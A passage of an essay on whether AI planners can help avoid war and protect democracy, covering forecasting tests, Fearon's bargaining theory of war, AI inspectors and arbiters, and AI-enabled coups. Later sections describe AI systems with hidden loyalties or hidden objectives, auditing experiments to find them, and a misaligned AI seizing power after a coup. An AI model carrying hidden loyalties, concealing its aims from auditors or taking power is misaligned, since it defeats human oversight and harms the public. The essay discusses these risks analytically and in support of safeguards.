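One way to avoid the wait is to test the planner on past events. Researchers could give it the situation of July 1914 and see whether it predicts a general war. But an ordinary language model was trained on many accounts of the First World War, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it can forecast. Researchers call this problem lookahead bias, and the cleanest way to avoid it is to train a model only on text from before the date in question. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a series of such models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before a yearly cutoff. The model with text from before 2024 had no knowledge of Claude Code, a product released in 2025, and made up an answer when asked about it. The paper also found that lookahead gave a statistically significant advantage in financial forecasting.

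*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model whose training text ends just before the First World War, and notes that a team of economic historians has built others with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Later text is hard to keep out because the text of old books comes from modern scans. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". That phrase is harmless, but a modern editor's introduction to a diplomat's letters could reveal to the model that the war happened.

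Models like these are also much weaker than the ones a cabinet would use. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats its models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what can be predicted without leakage. Such models are therefore better suited to comparing methods than to approving a particular planner. Researchers could use one to test, for example, whether a game master does better when it first looks up how often similar crises ended in war. Forethought suggests work of this kind.

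Developers of commercial forecasters use a quicker method, giving their AI a snapshot of past data, changing its instructions and running the same questions again, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against relying on claims of skill based on such reruns. In one of its examples, an AI scored 0.0934 on 177 old questions, against 0.0952 for a crowd of human forecasters (lower is better). But the developers had afterwards applied a statistical correction to the AI's probabilities and not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the AI scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The review favors live tournaments, in which nobody knows the answers yet.

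History is also of limited use for checking plans, because nobody knows how an untried plan would have turned out. On 26 July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed a conference of four powers to settle the crisis, and Germany refused. A planner trained on text up to 1913 might recommend the same conference, but nobody knows whether it would have prevented the war if Germany had agreed.

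A checker could instead examine each part of the plan separately. Engineers can check a claim about how long B's launchers take to prepare, forecasters with a track record can estimate how likely B's leader is to answer the telephone, and a computer can check the arithmetic. This approach relies on arguments usually being easier to follow than to discover. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, for example, which took people thousands of years to discover. Estimating the chance of each step also shows how uncertain the whole plan is. If a plan needs twelve steps to go right and each has an independent 95 per cent chance, the whole plan has a 54 per cent chance, however convincing each step looks. But a plan can pass every check on logic and arithmetic and still fail because of one unsupported guess about B's leader. Checking the steps also won't reveal a missing one.

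A second AI might find the missing step. A cabinet could ask it to criticize the plan, and perhaps let the first AI reply. Some forecasting companies already have models from different developers debate a question before settling on an answer. The benefit depends on how different the two AIs are. If each misses one serious flaw in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. If they learned from much the same text and tend to miss the same flaws, the second may add almost nothing. Criticism is most useful when it points to something people can check, such as an old exercise in which B moved its launchers in the same way. If the AIs argue only about B's character, the ministers may simply side with the more persuasive one.

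Human experts can contribute information that no model has had access to, such as how B's negotiators behaved in private. But most of them have no scored track record either, so their approval may show only that the plan resembles what they would have suggested. They would probably approve a mediocre conventional plan more readily than a good but unusual one.

Small, reversible trials test a plan in practice. One state could withdraw a battalion for two days and see whether its rival does the same. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and in August the Americans, British and Soviets signed a treaty banning such tests. The three governments had already agreed to hold talks, so the announcement may not have caused the treaty, but the United States gave up little by making it and Kennedy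 could have reversed it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends reversible actions as a way for people to keep control of automated systems in general.

Some steps can't be tried on a small scale first, such as bombing the militia's camp, and A can't take back what it has told B about its own limits. B may also behave well during a trial because it knows A is watching, then take advantage of a larger withdrawal. An AI with hidden aims could pass the same sort of test. Even so, a trial produces new information about B, while most of the other checks only use what A already knows.

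### Can anyone train an AI to be good at strategy?

Many of these checks need people who can tell good strategic reasoning from bad, and AI developers need such people for training. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2026), in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, propose working on this problem under the name "automated macrostrategy". Macrostrategy is reasoning about very large questions, such as which new technologies will be dangerous or how to design institutions for a world with advanced AI. They think strategic judgement will lag behind skills that are easier to train, because correct answers are hard to find, good examples are rare, and the people who usually rate an AI's answers may not be competent to rate these. METR's finding that AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments suggests that the lag is real.

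MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building training data and benchmarks by hand. An organisation could pay graduate students in philosophy and similar fields to write or rate arguments. Its benchmarks would distinguish good reasoning from flattery, agreeableness and the avoidance of taboo conclusions. Oesterheld and colleagues have already assembled a dataset of conceptual arguments rated by thoughtful people, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that useful training would need dozens of times more ratings. As with Forethought's other protective tools, they also want better supporting software and reserved computing power, and they would be prepared to spend well over $100 million on running the models. They suggest that all this might make AI good at macrostrategy three to six months earlier, but they don't derive that estimate from data.

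A benchmark of this kind would help catch bad arguments. But it would measure agreement with careful raters, and a model trained on the ratings might learn what impresses them. For example, an elegant argument that A's cabinet should telephone B would score well whether or not B's leader answered the call.

Ozzie Gooen, who develops software for analysing decisions, is more optimistic in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*. He points out that AI has improved at hard-to-verify parts of programming, such as writing code that is easy to maintain. He would test strategic ability by having an AI predict what particular experts would conclude after long deliberation, or play complex strategy games such as Civilization 5. He would also check whether its answers are consistent and whether a larger model gives different ones. The games produce a clear winner, but their rules are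 fixed and a player can start again, so they are a poor guide to how B's generals would act.

Gooen also thinks people would be better off listening to an AI that was about twice as good as the best human experts and more honest, since they already defer to columnists, consultants and other experts, many of whom have serious biases. He would build up trust gradually and use that AI to help decide whether to rely on a stronger one. He compares this with the way people trust electrical engineers without understanding their computers. The comparison is weak for strategy, because people can easily tell when a computer doesn't work, but a bad plan for avoiding war may look successful for decades.

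For the long term, he also suggests recording an AI's strategy now and having a much more trusted AI grade it in ten years. This could eventually expose a bad planner, but the grade would come too late to help the cabinet. The later AI couldn't observe what would have happened under a different strategy, either.

Forethought would base trust in AI tools on their track record, and it wants developers to publish where their tools do well and where they do badly. Its forecasting tool might warn users when a question falls in an area where the tool's record is weak. The cabinet could therefore defer to the AI on the kinds of question it has repeatedly answered well and argue about the rest. For example, the cabinet might accept the AI's estimate of how often similar incidents led to fighting, but it would have to judge for itself whether to offer the brigades. Forethought also hopes that the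 parts of a scenario that have come true can show how far to trust the parts still to come. That helps somewhat, although the parts that resolve first are usually easier to predict. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that deciding what to do with a forecast may be the harder job anyway.

### Would a more intelligent planner see further ahead?

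People trust a chess engine's moves without an explanation because it wins. If a future AI were as much better than people at statecraft, a cabinet might reasonably follow its plans without understanding them. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that AI will gain such an advantage. They argue mainly against the fear that an AI with long-term goals of its own could defeat humanity, but their argument applies equally to an AI that plans for peace.

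They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields. They argue that its advantage should be greatest in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. The advantage should shrink as plans reach further ahead and depend on more people, because small differences grow until nobody can predict the result. An advanced weather model easily beats a simple one for the coming days, but for a date months away neither does much better than the seasonal average. A sixty-branch strategy for A and B would have the same limit.

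Their essay contrasts two companies. In one, an AI adviser explains how a decision would improve something measurable, such as market share, and people decide. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a long strategy that has no short explanation, so the board has to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies would help outside games. Training an AI to produce them would also be difficult. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of failure, only about one attempt in 200 survives fifty steps, so the AI rarely has a successful attempt to learn from. A government also can't go back and try a different move, as a chess program can.

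Barak and Edelman's most concrete evidence is a set of cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of large companies about 0.85 and members of parliament about 0.7. The pair say that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies and voters choose leaders for many qualities besides strategy, and the tests measured none of the differences between a human and a machine that can read every cable in the foreign ministry. Gooen, by contrast, thinks AI might outdo most executives at high-level strategy fairly easily, since they spend less than a fifth of their time on it and probably didn't get their jobs by excelling at it.

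The comparison with weather is also open to question. Wealth, technology and alliances can build up over decades instead of fading, and a planner can aim at them without predicting particular events. For example, a government can train more diplomats before it knows which crisis they will handle. Barak and Edelman could answer that simple rules already capture most of what is predictable about such trends, which leaves a cleverer planner little to add.

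Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar but more testable position in 2025. They argued that some fields have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time. This counts against the prediction but does not refute it, because one tournament is a small sample and its human entrants were not organised as a trained team. *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such results to exhibition matches. It also attributes AI's advantage more to labour than to deep insight, since a model can do in half an hour research that would take the author a week.

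We can partly measure how much further ahead greater skill lets forecasters predict. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that the best human forecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Greater skill therefore increased the range fivefold, more than the 2022 essay might lead one to expect, but the range was still less than a year.

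Others expect AI to overcome this limit. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that the AI to worry about is a "strategically superhuman" agent, which would outdo even the best groups of people at strategic action. Such agents could take humanity past a point of no return even if AI remained unremarkable at other things. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but it has no bearing on whether geopolitical forecasts have an irreducible error.

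Much of the dispute is about whether a superb strategist has to see far ahead. An AI that forecast only three days ahead but revised its plan every hour could still have a large advantage over a slower opponent after a year. Chaos does not prevent that kind of advantage. Barak and Edelman would reply that people with good short-range AI could do the same, which is plausible if those people can decide quickly enough. Frequent revision also makes the planner easier for A's cabinet to check, because the cabinet can compare each short forecast with the result within days and drop the plan when the results turn bad. The cabinet could not do this with a strategy that produced benefits only after ten years of obedience.

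## How could AI planning remove the causes of war?

A plan can prevent a war only by changing something that would otherwise have caused it. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon (1995) asked why two governments that both think clearly would ever fight. War kills soldiers and uses up money, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever border the war left behind. An explanation therefore has to show why the two sides failed to reach a deal that both preferred. Saying that a government expected to win, or that no world police force was there to stop it, doesn't explain much.

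### The deals that beat a war

Suppose the explosion at A's border post is part of an old dispute over a valley, and the winner of a war would take all of it. Let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the harm war would do to A and B, measured as shares of the valley's value. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers peace if it gets more than p − a of the valley, and B prefers peace if A gets less than p + b. The shares in between, which both sides prefer to fighting, are the bargaining range.

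With p = 0.6, a = 0.1 and b = 0.15, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.75. If A takes 60 per cent of the valley, it is 10 points better off than it could expect to be after a war, and B is 15 points better off. The range is always a + b wide, so a stronger army gets its owner a larger share without eliminating the deals that both sides prefer to war.

This result assumes that each side has some true odds of winning the war, that neither leader likes gambling for everything, and that the two sides can divide the valley. The losses from war also count relative to how much a leader values the valley, so the range is narrower if a leader would sacrifice almost anything for it.

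### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose the costs stay the same but the two governments disagree about the odds. A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, and B puts A's chance at 0.4. A demands at least 0.7 of the valley and B concedes at most 0.55, so no share satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than a + b, which is 0.25 here.

An inspection could restore a range of settlements that both governments prefer to war. A might learn that B's launchers are more reliable than it thought, and B might learn that A has more trained brigades. Suppose A's estimate of its own chance of winning falls to 0.65, and B's estimate of A's chance rises to 0.55. The estimates still differ, but by 10 percentage points instead of 40. A now needs a share of at least 0.55 and B would concede up to 0.7, so both would prefer any share in between to war.

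Fearon argues that rival governments can't credibly tell each other what they know, because each side gains by seeming stronger or more determined than it is, or by hiding a strength it wants to use in a surprise attack. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the state secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Governments tend to believe only signals that a bluffer would be unwilling to send, such as mobilising an army, and those signals can start the war they were meant to prevent.

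Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. He had better intelligence about Russian forces than the Russians had about his. But Russia would not have believed Japan if it had announced these odds, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

War can also start when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose both know that p is 0.6, but A knows only that B's cost lies between 0 and 0.3, with every value equally likely. A could safely demand 60 per cent of the valley. In Fearon's model, where A makes one demand and B accepts or fights, A does best to demand 70 per cent. B then fights if its cost is below 0.1, a one-in-three chance. A expects ⅔ × 0.7 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.633, so it risks war for an average gain of about three points over the safe demand.

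### Promises that cannot bind

A commitment problem can cause a war even between governments that have no secrets from each other. Both would benefit from a deal, but they don't reach one because nothing could make one of them keep it later.

Suppose everyone knows that A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 this year and that a new missile will raise it permanently to 0.8 next year. Both governments value each year at 90 per cent of the year before, so holding the valley for ever is worth ten times as much as holding it for this year alone. In a war, B would lose the equivalent of 15 per cent of that total, or 1.5 years of holding the valley. Both governments would still prefer a permanent division that gave A between 50 and 75 per cent of the valley to fighting now. But from next year A could demand 95 per cent, and B would give in because it could expect no more than the remaining 5 per cent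 from fighting at worse odds.

B can work this out today. If it attacks now, it expects 10 × 0.4 − 1.5 = 2.5 years of the valley. If it waits, the most A can offer is the whole valley this year and 5 per cent of it in each of the next nine years, which comes to 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. So B attacks, although it will probably lose.

Fearon gives the general condition for such a preventive war:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

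Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year relative to this one. In the example, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.015. B would tolerate a rise in A's chance to 68 per cent, but not to 69. B fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger, even if A never attacked. German leaders similarly feared Russia's growing army in 1914.

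Surprise attacks create another commitment problem. Suppose that striking first would raise A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.75, and being struck first would lower it to 0.45. A deal would have to give A at least 0.65 to keep it from attacking and at most 0.6 to keep B from attacking, so no deal would prevent war. Fearon thinks the advantage of striking first is rarely so large, and more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, leaving less room for misjudgement. Territory can also create a commitment problem if it brings military strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

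### Thrones, mistakes and rulers who profit

Some disputes are over things that seem impossible to divide, such as which prince should take a throne. Fearon doubts that indivisibility often causes wars, because governments can pay compensation, trade one issue for another or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When governments can't make such a deal, domestic politics is usually the reason.

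Fearon sets aside leaders who make mistakes and leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the losses, though he thinks both matter. One of his observations suggests that mistakes may matter a great deal. If governments often disagreed because of secrets about their military strength, leaders should take a rival's refusal to back down as a sign that the rival is stronger than they had assumed. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis.

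Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a given crisis ends in war. An AI that removed some of these conditions would therefore make wars rarer, but nobody could say which wars it had prevented.

### A remedy for each cause

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers how AI would affect each cause on Fearon's list during a "takeoff", a period in which AI automates scientific research, and technology (including weapons) advances much faster than now. The table sets out his analysis.

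| Cause of war | How a takeoff could make it worse | AI remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Secret advances become more common and more valuable | Confidential arms inspection |
| Commitment problems | A state far ahead could break its promises without fearing retaliation | AI arbiters of treaties |
| Indivisible issues | New disputes arise, such as whether anyone may build powerful AI | A wider search for possible deals |
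| Leaders' errors | Leaders face weapons and situations without precedent | Decision support and automated negotiation |
| Leaders who gain from war | Rulers need less support from other people, and elections restrain them less | Tools for democratic accountability |

He adds national pride, which makes governments reluctant to give up any sovereignty and which AI-written persuasion could either inflame or calm. Of the remedies, he tentatively favours inspection, negotiation and accountability.

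### An inspector that keeps secrets

In 1904 Japan could not have proved its strength without giving away its plans, but a trusted inspector might have reported its strength and kept the plans secret. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes an AI auditor that would work this way. Once the two sides had agreed on the questions, the auditor would go through all of one side's data, request anything that seemed to be missing, and send both governments its answers. It would also report how good its access had been and whether anyone had tried to mislead it, and then delete the data.

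A could ask how many of B's launchers can fire within six hours and learn the number without learning where they are. But to bring the two estimates of p closer together, the auditor might have to examine both armies and work out who would win. Nobody has a well-tested way to do that, for the same reasons that plans for peace are hard to test. Disclosing the answer could also make it out of date immediately. Japan's even odds depended on attacking immediately, and if Russia had believed them, it would have sent reinforcements. Inspection works better for strengths that disclosure doesn't reduce, such as the size of a stockpile.

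The technical requirements are hard to meet. The auditor has to detect when B has given it fake records. Both sides need proof of which program is running, and proof that the hardware can't keep or leak the data. An auditor that can only read files will miss a launcher hidden in a barn, so Forethought imagines robots that visit sites and interview staff. It suggests starting with legal and financial audits, where mistakes do less harm.

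Spying with AI could reveal some of the same facts without B's consent. Cotton-Barratt sees some value in spying to learn how far a rival has got, rather than to steal its technology. But AI will also help states keep their secrets, so it is unclear whether they will end up knowing more about each other.

### What a negotiator cannot do

In Forethought's design for automated negotiation, each government has an AI delegate, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral AI mediator. A delegate reads the documents, questions its own government about what it wants, chooses a strategy and asks for instructions when unsure about something important. The mediator keeps each side's secrets and looks for a deal both would like.

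AI has already helped groups of people find common ground, but using it in talks between nuclear powers would require a level of security that doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows how to make sure that an AI delegate serves its government's real interests instead of telling ministers what they want to hear.

There is a further limit that no increase in intelligence would remove. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who each know privately what an object is worth to them. Suppose the ranges of possible values overlap, and neither person can rule out any value within the other's range. The theorem then says that no bargaining procedure can do all of the following without an outside subsidy:

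- give both people a reason to be honest
- leave neither of them expecting to lose by taking part
- produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does

The proof covers every possible procedure, including any that a superhuman mediator might invent. A mediator could reproduce the result of bluffing under any set of rules by asking people for their true values and then bluffing for them. The proof therefore only has to cover procedures in which people do best by being honest, and none of these meets all the requirements.

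If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best possible procedure makes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 above the seller's. It misses 44 per cent of the sales that would benefit both people, but these are the least valuable ones, so the pair lose only 16 per cent of the possible gains. Even a simple fixed price loses at most half of the gains if the median seller values the object less than the median buyer, as McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*.

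*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) points out that war differs from this kind of sale because both governments know some settlement would be better than fighting, and either can still choose war after seeing the terms. The paper found that the prospects for peace depend on which information is secret.

If the costs of war are the only secret, giving A a share equal to its known chance of winning guarantees peace. With p at 0.6, A gets 60 per cent, and both sides prefer that to war whatever their costs. This rule works because neither side can improve its terms by pretending to be more determined. If costs can be as low as zero, no procedure that guarantees peace can let a side gain on average by pretending. But A might refuse a procedure like this, because in the earlier example it expected 63.3 per cent from a demand that carried a one-in-three risk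 of war.

Secrets about military strength are harder to deal with. Each government's estimate of A's chance of winning depends on what it knows about its own army. Fey and Ramsay prove that if A's highest possible estimate exceeds B's lowest by more than the combined costs of war, every procedure leaves some risk of war as long as either side may refuse the terms. If those estimates were 0.8 and 0.4, no mediator could guarantee peace, but if an inspection narrowed them to 0.65 and 0.55, giving A a fixed share of 0.6 would satisfy even the most confident government on each side.

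There are ways around the problem. A third country could pay both sides to settle, which is consistent with the theorem. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that a buyer and a seller can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough. Their result is about trade, but governments facing a nuclear war may well be that cautious.

Forethought accepts that lying to the mediator will sometimes be advantageous, but hopes to make such occasions rare, or at least hard to recognise. Making them hard to recognise seems unlikely to work for long, because a more capable delegate would be better at spotting them.

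### An arbiter with something to take away

Cotton-Barratt proposes solving commitment problems with an AI that both sides understand and that has enough authority to enforce a treaty. Forethought describes how such an arbiter might work. The arbiter would turn the agreement into explicit terms and have both sides confirm them. In a dispute, it would collect the documents, interview each side, simulate a debate between reasonable points of view and give reasons for its ruling. Any penalty would come automatically out of a deposit. The losing side could pay to have the ruling reviewed, or pay more for human reviewers.

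Current language models can do basic versions of most of this. They don't yet have the judgement for high-stakes cases, and they can't reliably weigh conflicting digital evidence about physical events. If A and B each produced a video of the explosion at the border post, the arbiter might have to decide which was forged. Both sides would also want to verify that the arbiter was neutral, which isn't yet possible.

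The deposit raises a problem that better AI would not solve. In the preventive-war example, A could break its promise to keep only 60 per cent of the valley and take 95 per cent instead, gaining 35 percentage points every year. To deter that, the deposit would have to be worth more than the entire valley's value over three and a half years. It would also have to stay out of A's reach after A became stronger, and a third country holding it might return it under threat. The arbiter can rule against A, but another power has to enforce the ruling.

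Fearon describes a solution that needs no enforcer. A rising state can limit the source of its new strength or give some of it away, because it would rather do that than be attacked. European governments once expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. A could deploy only a few of its new missiles and let an inspector confirm the number. Cotton-Barratt similarly proposes that states agree early about how to share both power over AI and its economic benefits, so that none sees a reason to attack before a rival's AI project gets too far ahead.

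Building trust in AI arbiters will take longer than building the software. Forethought suggests running an AI alongside ordinary arbitrators and comparing its rulings with theirs. This would show whether the AI understands contracts, but less about whether it can withstand a government trying to corrupt it. Cotton-Barratt says the world is a long way from being able to trust such arbiters.

### Advice for leaders and checks on them

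Decision support is the easiest remedy to start with, since A can use it without B's agreement. An AI could ask each minister to estimate A's probability of winning, then point out that B's refusal to back down may mean B is stronger than they think, a possibility Fearon found leaders overlooking. It could also look for compensation that would make a seemingly indivisible dispute divisible. AI is weak at conditional forecasts, which limits how far the cabinet should rely on it. If only A has such a system, B will also be uncertain about what advice A has received from it.

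Better advice does little to stop leaders who expect to gain from a war. For such cases, Forethought proposes a form of structured transparency in which an AI inside a sealed system compares a government's public claims with its internal records and reports mismatches without releasing the records. In 2004, an official British review found that the government's published dossier on Iraq's weapons had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. An AI with access to both the dossier and the underlying intelligence assessments might have flagged the omission before the invasion.

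Such a tool would need a law giving an oversight body access to the records, protection against officials who alter them, and very few false alarms. It could restrain an elected government, but a dictator in B would have no reason to install it. If only A used it, it might weaken A's position, because B could more easily tell when A was bluffing.

### Danger first, remedies later

Cotton-Barratt expects the risk of war to rise before these tools are powerful and trusted enough to reduce it. He also explains that uncertainty about whether AI will raise or lower the risk can make the expected risk higher. If the yearly risk of all-out war is 1 per cent without AI, and AI is equally likely to divide or multiply it by ten, the expected risk is the average of 0.1 and 10 per cent, or about 5 per cent.

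Automated negotiation will probably also arrive before confidential monitoring. This order is awkward because negotiation can guarantee peace only when the two sides already know enough about each other's strength. Forethought lists its six designs roughly from most to least achievable with present technology, with negotiation second and monitoring last. It also expects diplomats to adopt such tools later than businesses do.

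Cotton-Barratt would use the time before then to explain the dangers to leaders and work out agreements on sharing power. He thinks a lasting slowdown in AI would help, if anyone could bring it about. A temporary pause could backfire by making later progress more sudden, especially if some states kept working in secret.

Governments also have some experience, from before modern AI, with inspections that protect secrets. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. They could X-ray part of a missile as it left to tell whether it was a permitted or banned type, without seeing the rest of its design. A and B could start with similar inspectors and equipment at their launcher bases. An AI could then answer the same narrow questions alongside the inspectors, so both governments could see how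 often it was right before relying on it for anything larger.

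## How could AI help protect democratic institutions?

A crisis like the one between A and B can damage a democracy even if no war follows. Suppose A's government takes emergency powers that night, postpones an election and closes two newspapers for printing the positions of its brigades. If B's launchers go back to their bases but the emergency powers stay, A has begun democratic backsliding, in which those in power gradually weaken elections, courts, the press or other checks on them. Backsliding is hard to resist because each step can be small and legal. The party that won Hungary's 2010 election used its two-thirds majority in parliament to replace the constitution, enlarge the constitutional court and redraw the electoral districts, all by lawful votes.

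A coup is quicker and usually illegal, and it has always had one great weakness, which is that it needs a lot of people.

### Rulers have needed other people

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and lawmakers got into the building and voted against martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later, it said the vote had been possible partly because soldiers and police obeyed half-heartedly.

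Anyone who wanted to seize power has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, which has helped protect democracy. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group or even one person could seize power without them, in an established democracy as well as a fragile one.

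The more people an illegal order requires, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or expose it. Suppose it takes 500 people to carry out, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 obey and keep quiet is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people are needed, the chance is 82 per cent. Real officials watch their colleagues and tend to obey or refuse together, but 20 people are still much easier to control than 500.

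The report describes three ways this could happen. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. People inside an AI company could give a system a hidden loyalty that it reveals only after a government depends on it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and gain such a large advantage that nobody could restrain them.

*Liberty by Design*, a 2025 essay on governing an automated society, calls the people who might refuse an order or expose it "implicit guardrails". No constitution mentions them, so a government could automate their jobs without breaking any law. This seems to me the strongest part of the case. It applies even if nobody is planning a coup, because a ministry that replaces clerks to save money loses the same protection.

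The timing is much less certain. Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, and AI agents that fail half of their day-long tasks could not staff an army. Power could also become concentrated without a coup, while elections continue but decide less and less. In a podcast episode presented by Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks on power that evolved over centuries to work at human speed will still work in a government with vast AI workforces.

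### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to make and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

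Rules are easiest to write for clear cases. For example, a ministry's AI could be required to refuse any order to delete the electoral roll, no matter who gives it. Martial law is harder. South Korea's President Yoon claimed legal authority for his decree, and an AI in his defence ministry would have had to judge that claim within minutes. It might be more practical to require the AI to notify the legislature and the courts automatically when it receives certain kinds of order, and to wait for their answer. That would restore some of the delay that reluctant soldiers caused in Seoul.

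An AI that refuses orders might also resist people trying to correct it. But a coup carried out with AI could also lead to people losing control of the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it, which would give a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. If the commenter is right, preventing coups also makes an AI takeover less likely, but we would still need to decide how much freedom an AI should have to refuse orders.

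Researchers have done some early tests of audits for hidden loyalties. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. The objective was not loyalty to a person, and the teams knew there was something to find, so a real audit would be harder. Still, the result suggests that outside auditors need a legal right to inspect a model's internals and training data.

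Sharing powerful AI systems conflicts with keeping them away from criminals. Under its Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to a model with strong cyber capabilities and withheld it from the public. *The Coup That Arrived Early*, a forum essay, says this is already the exclusive access that the coup report warns about, which is risky whatever the developer intends. The essay is right that Anthropic chose who got access. But a group of partners is less dangerous than one company acting alone, and publishing a tool for breaking into computers would let a great many people use it for attacks. Including an independent public auditor in such programmes would reduce the risk from exclusive access without much increasing the risk of attacks.

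Nobody knows how much any of these safeguards would help. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* counts a few dozen people working on the problem and says too few have tried anything to show what works. It gives one reason for some hope, which is that most powerful people would themselves lose if a rival took complete control.

### Checking what institutions say against what they know

Overseers are already heavily outnumbered. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American federal government for Congress, has roughly 3,500 staff to cover about two million civilian employees. If the government automates its work and the auditors don't, the auditors will fall further behind.

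Forethought's design for structured transparency, the sealed system that could have checked the British dossier on Iraq, would run continuously. An institution would regularly deposit its internal records, and the AI would compare them with its press releases, budgets and other publications. The AI would investigate any mismatches and send the serious ones to human reviewers at an oversight body. The reviewers would need a separate legal basis to see the records behind a finding.

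In a more modest version, existing auditors would use AI to analyze records they already have the right to read. This would need no new law, and current AI is reliable enough to make it useful. Any law for the continuous version would also have to cover contractors, because a public body's most important records may belong to them. Forethought suggests first trying the method on old scandals whose internal documents are now public.

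### What an auditor's AI could have found in the Horizon records

The British Post Office would make a good test. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that more than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and some 236 went to prison. The public inquiry linked 13 suicides to the scandal.

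In 2019 the High Court found that much of the accounting was unreliable. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) quotes the court's conclusion that Horizon was "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010. An AI with access to Fujitsu's Known Error Log, the helpdesk records and the detailed transaction data could have raised at least three kinds of alarm.

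- Impossible transactions. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and Horizon counted it four times. Fujitsu then found 112 duplicates of this kind at 88 branches over five years, most of which staff had already corrected. A bag of cash can arrive only once, so a simple rule that looked for repeated barcodes would have found them.
- Claims that conflict with the error log. The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was robust. All large software has an error log, so the existence of one proves little. The AI would have had to pick out errors that changed a branch's balance, such as the mismatch between receipts and payments that comes first in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019).
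- Shortfalls that cluster. One dishonest subpostmaster is believable. If dozens with clean records report unexplained losses after the same software change, the change is the likelier culprit.

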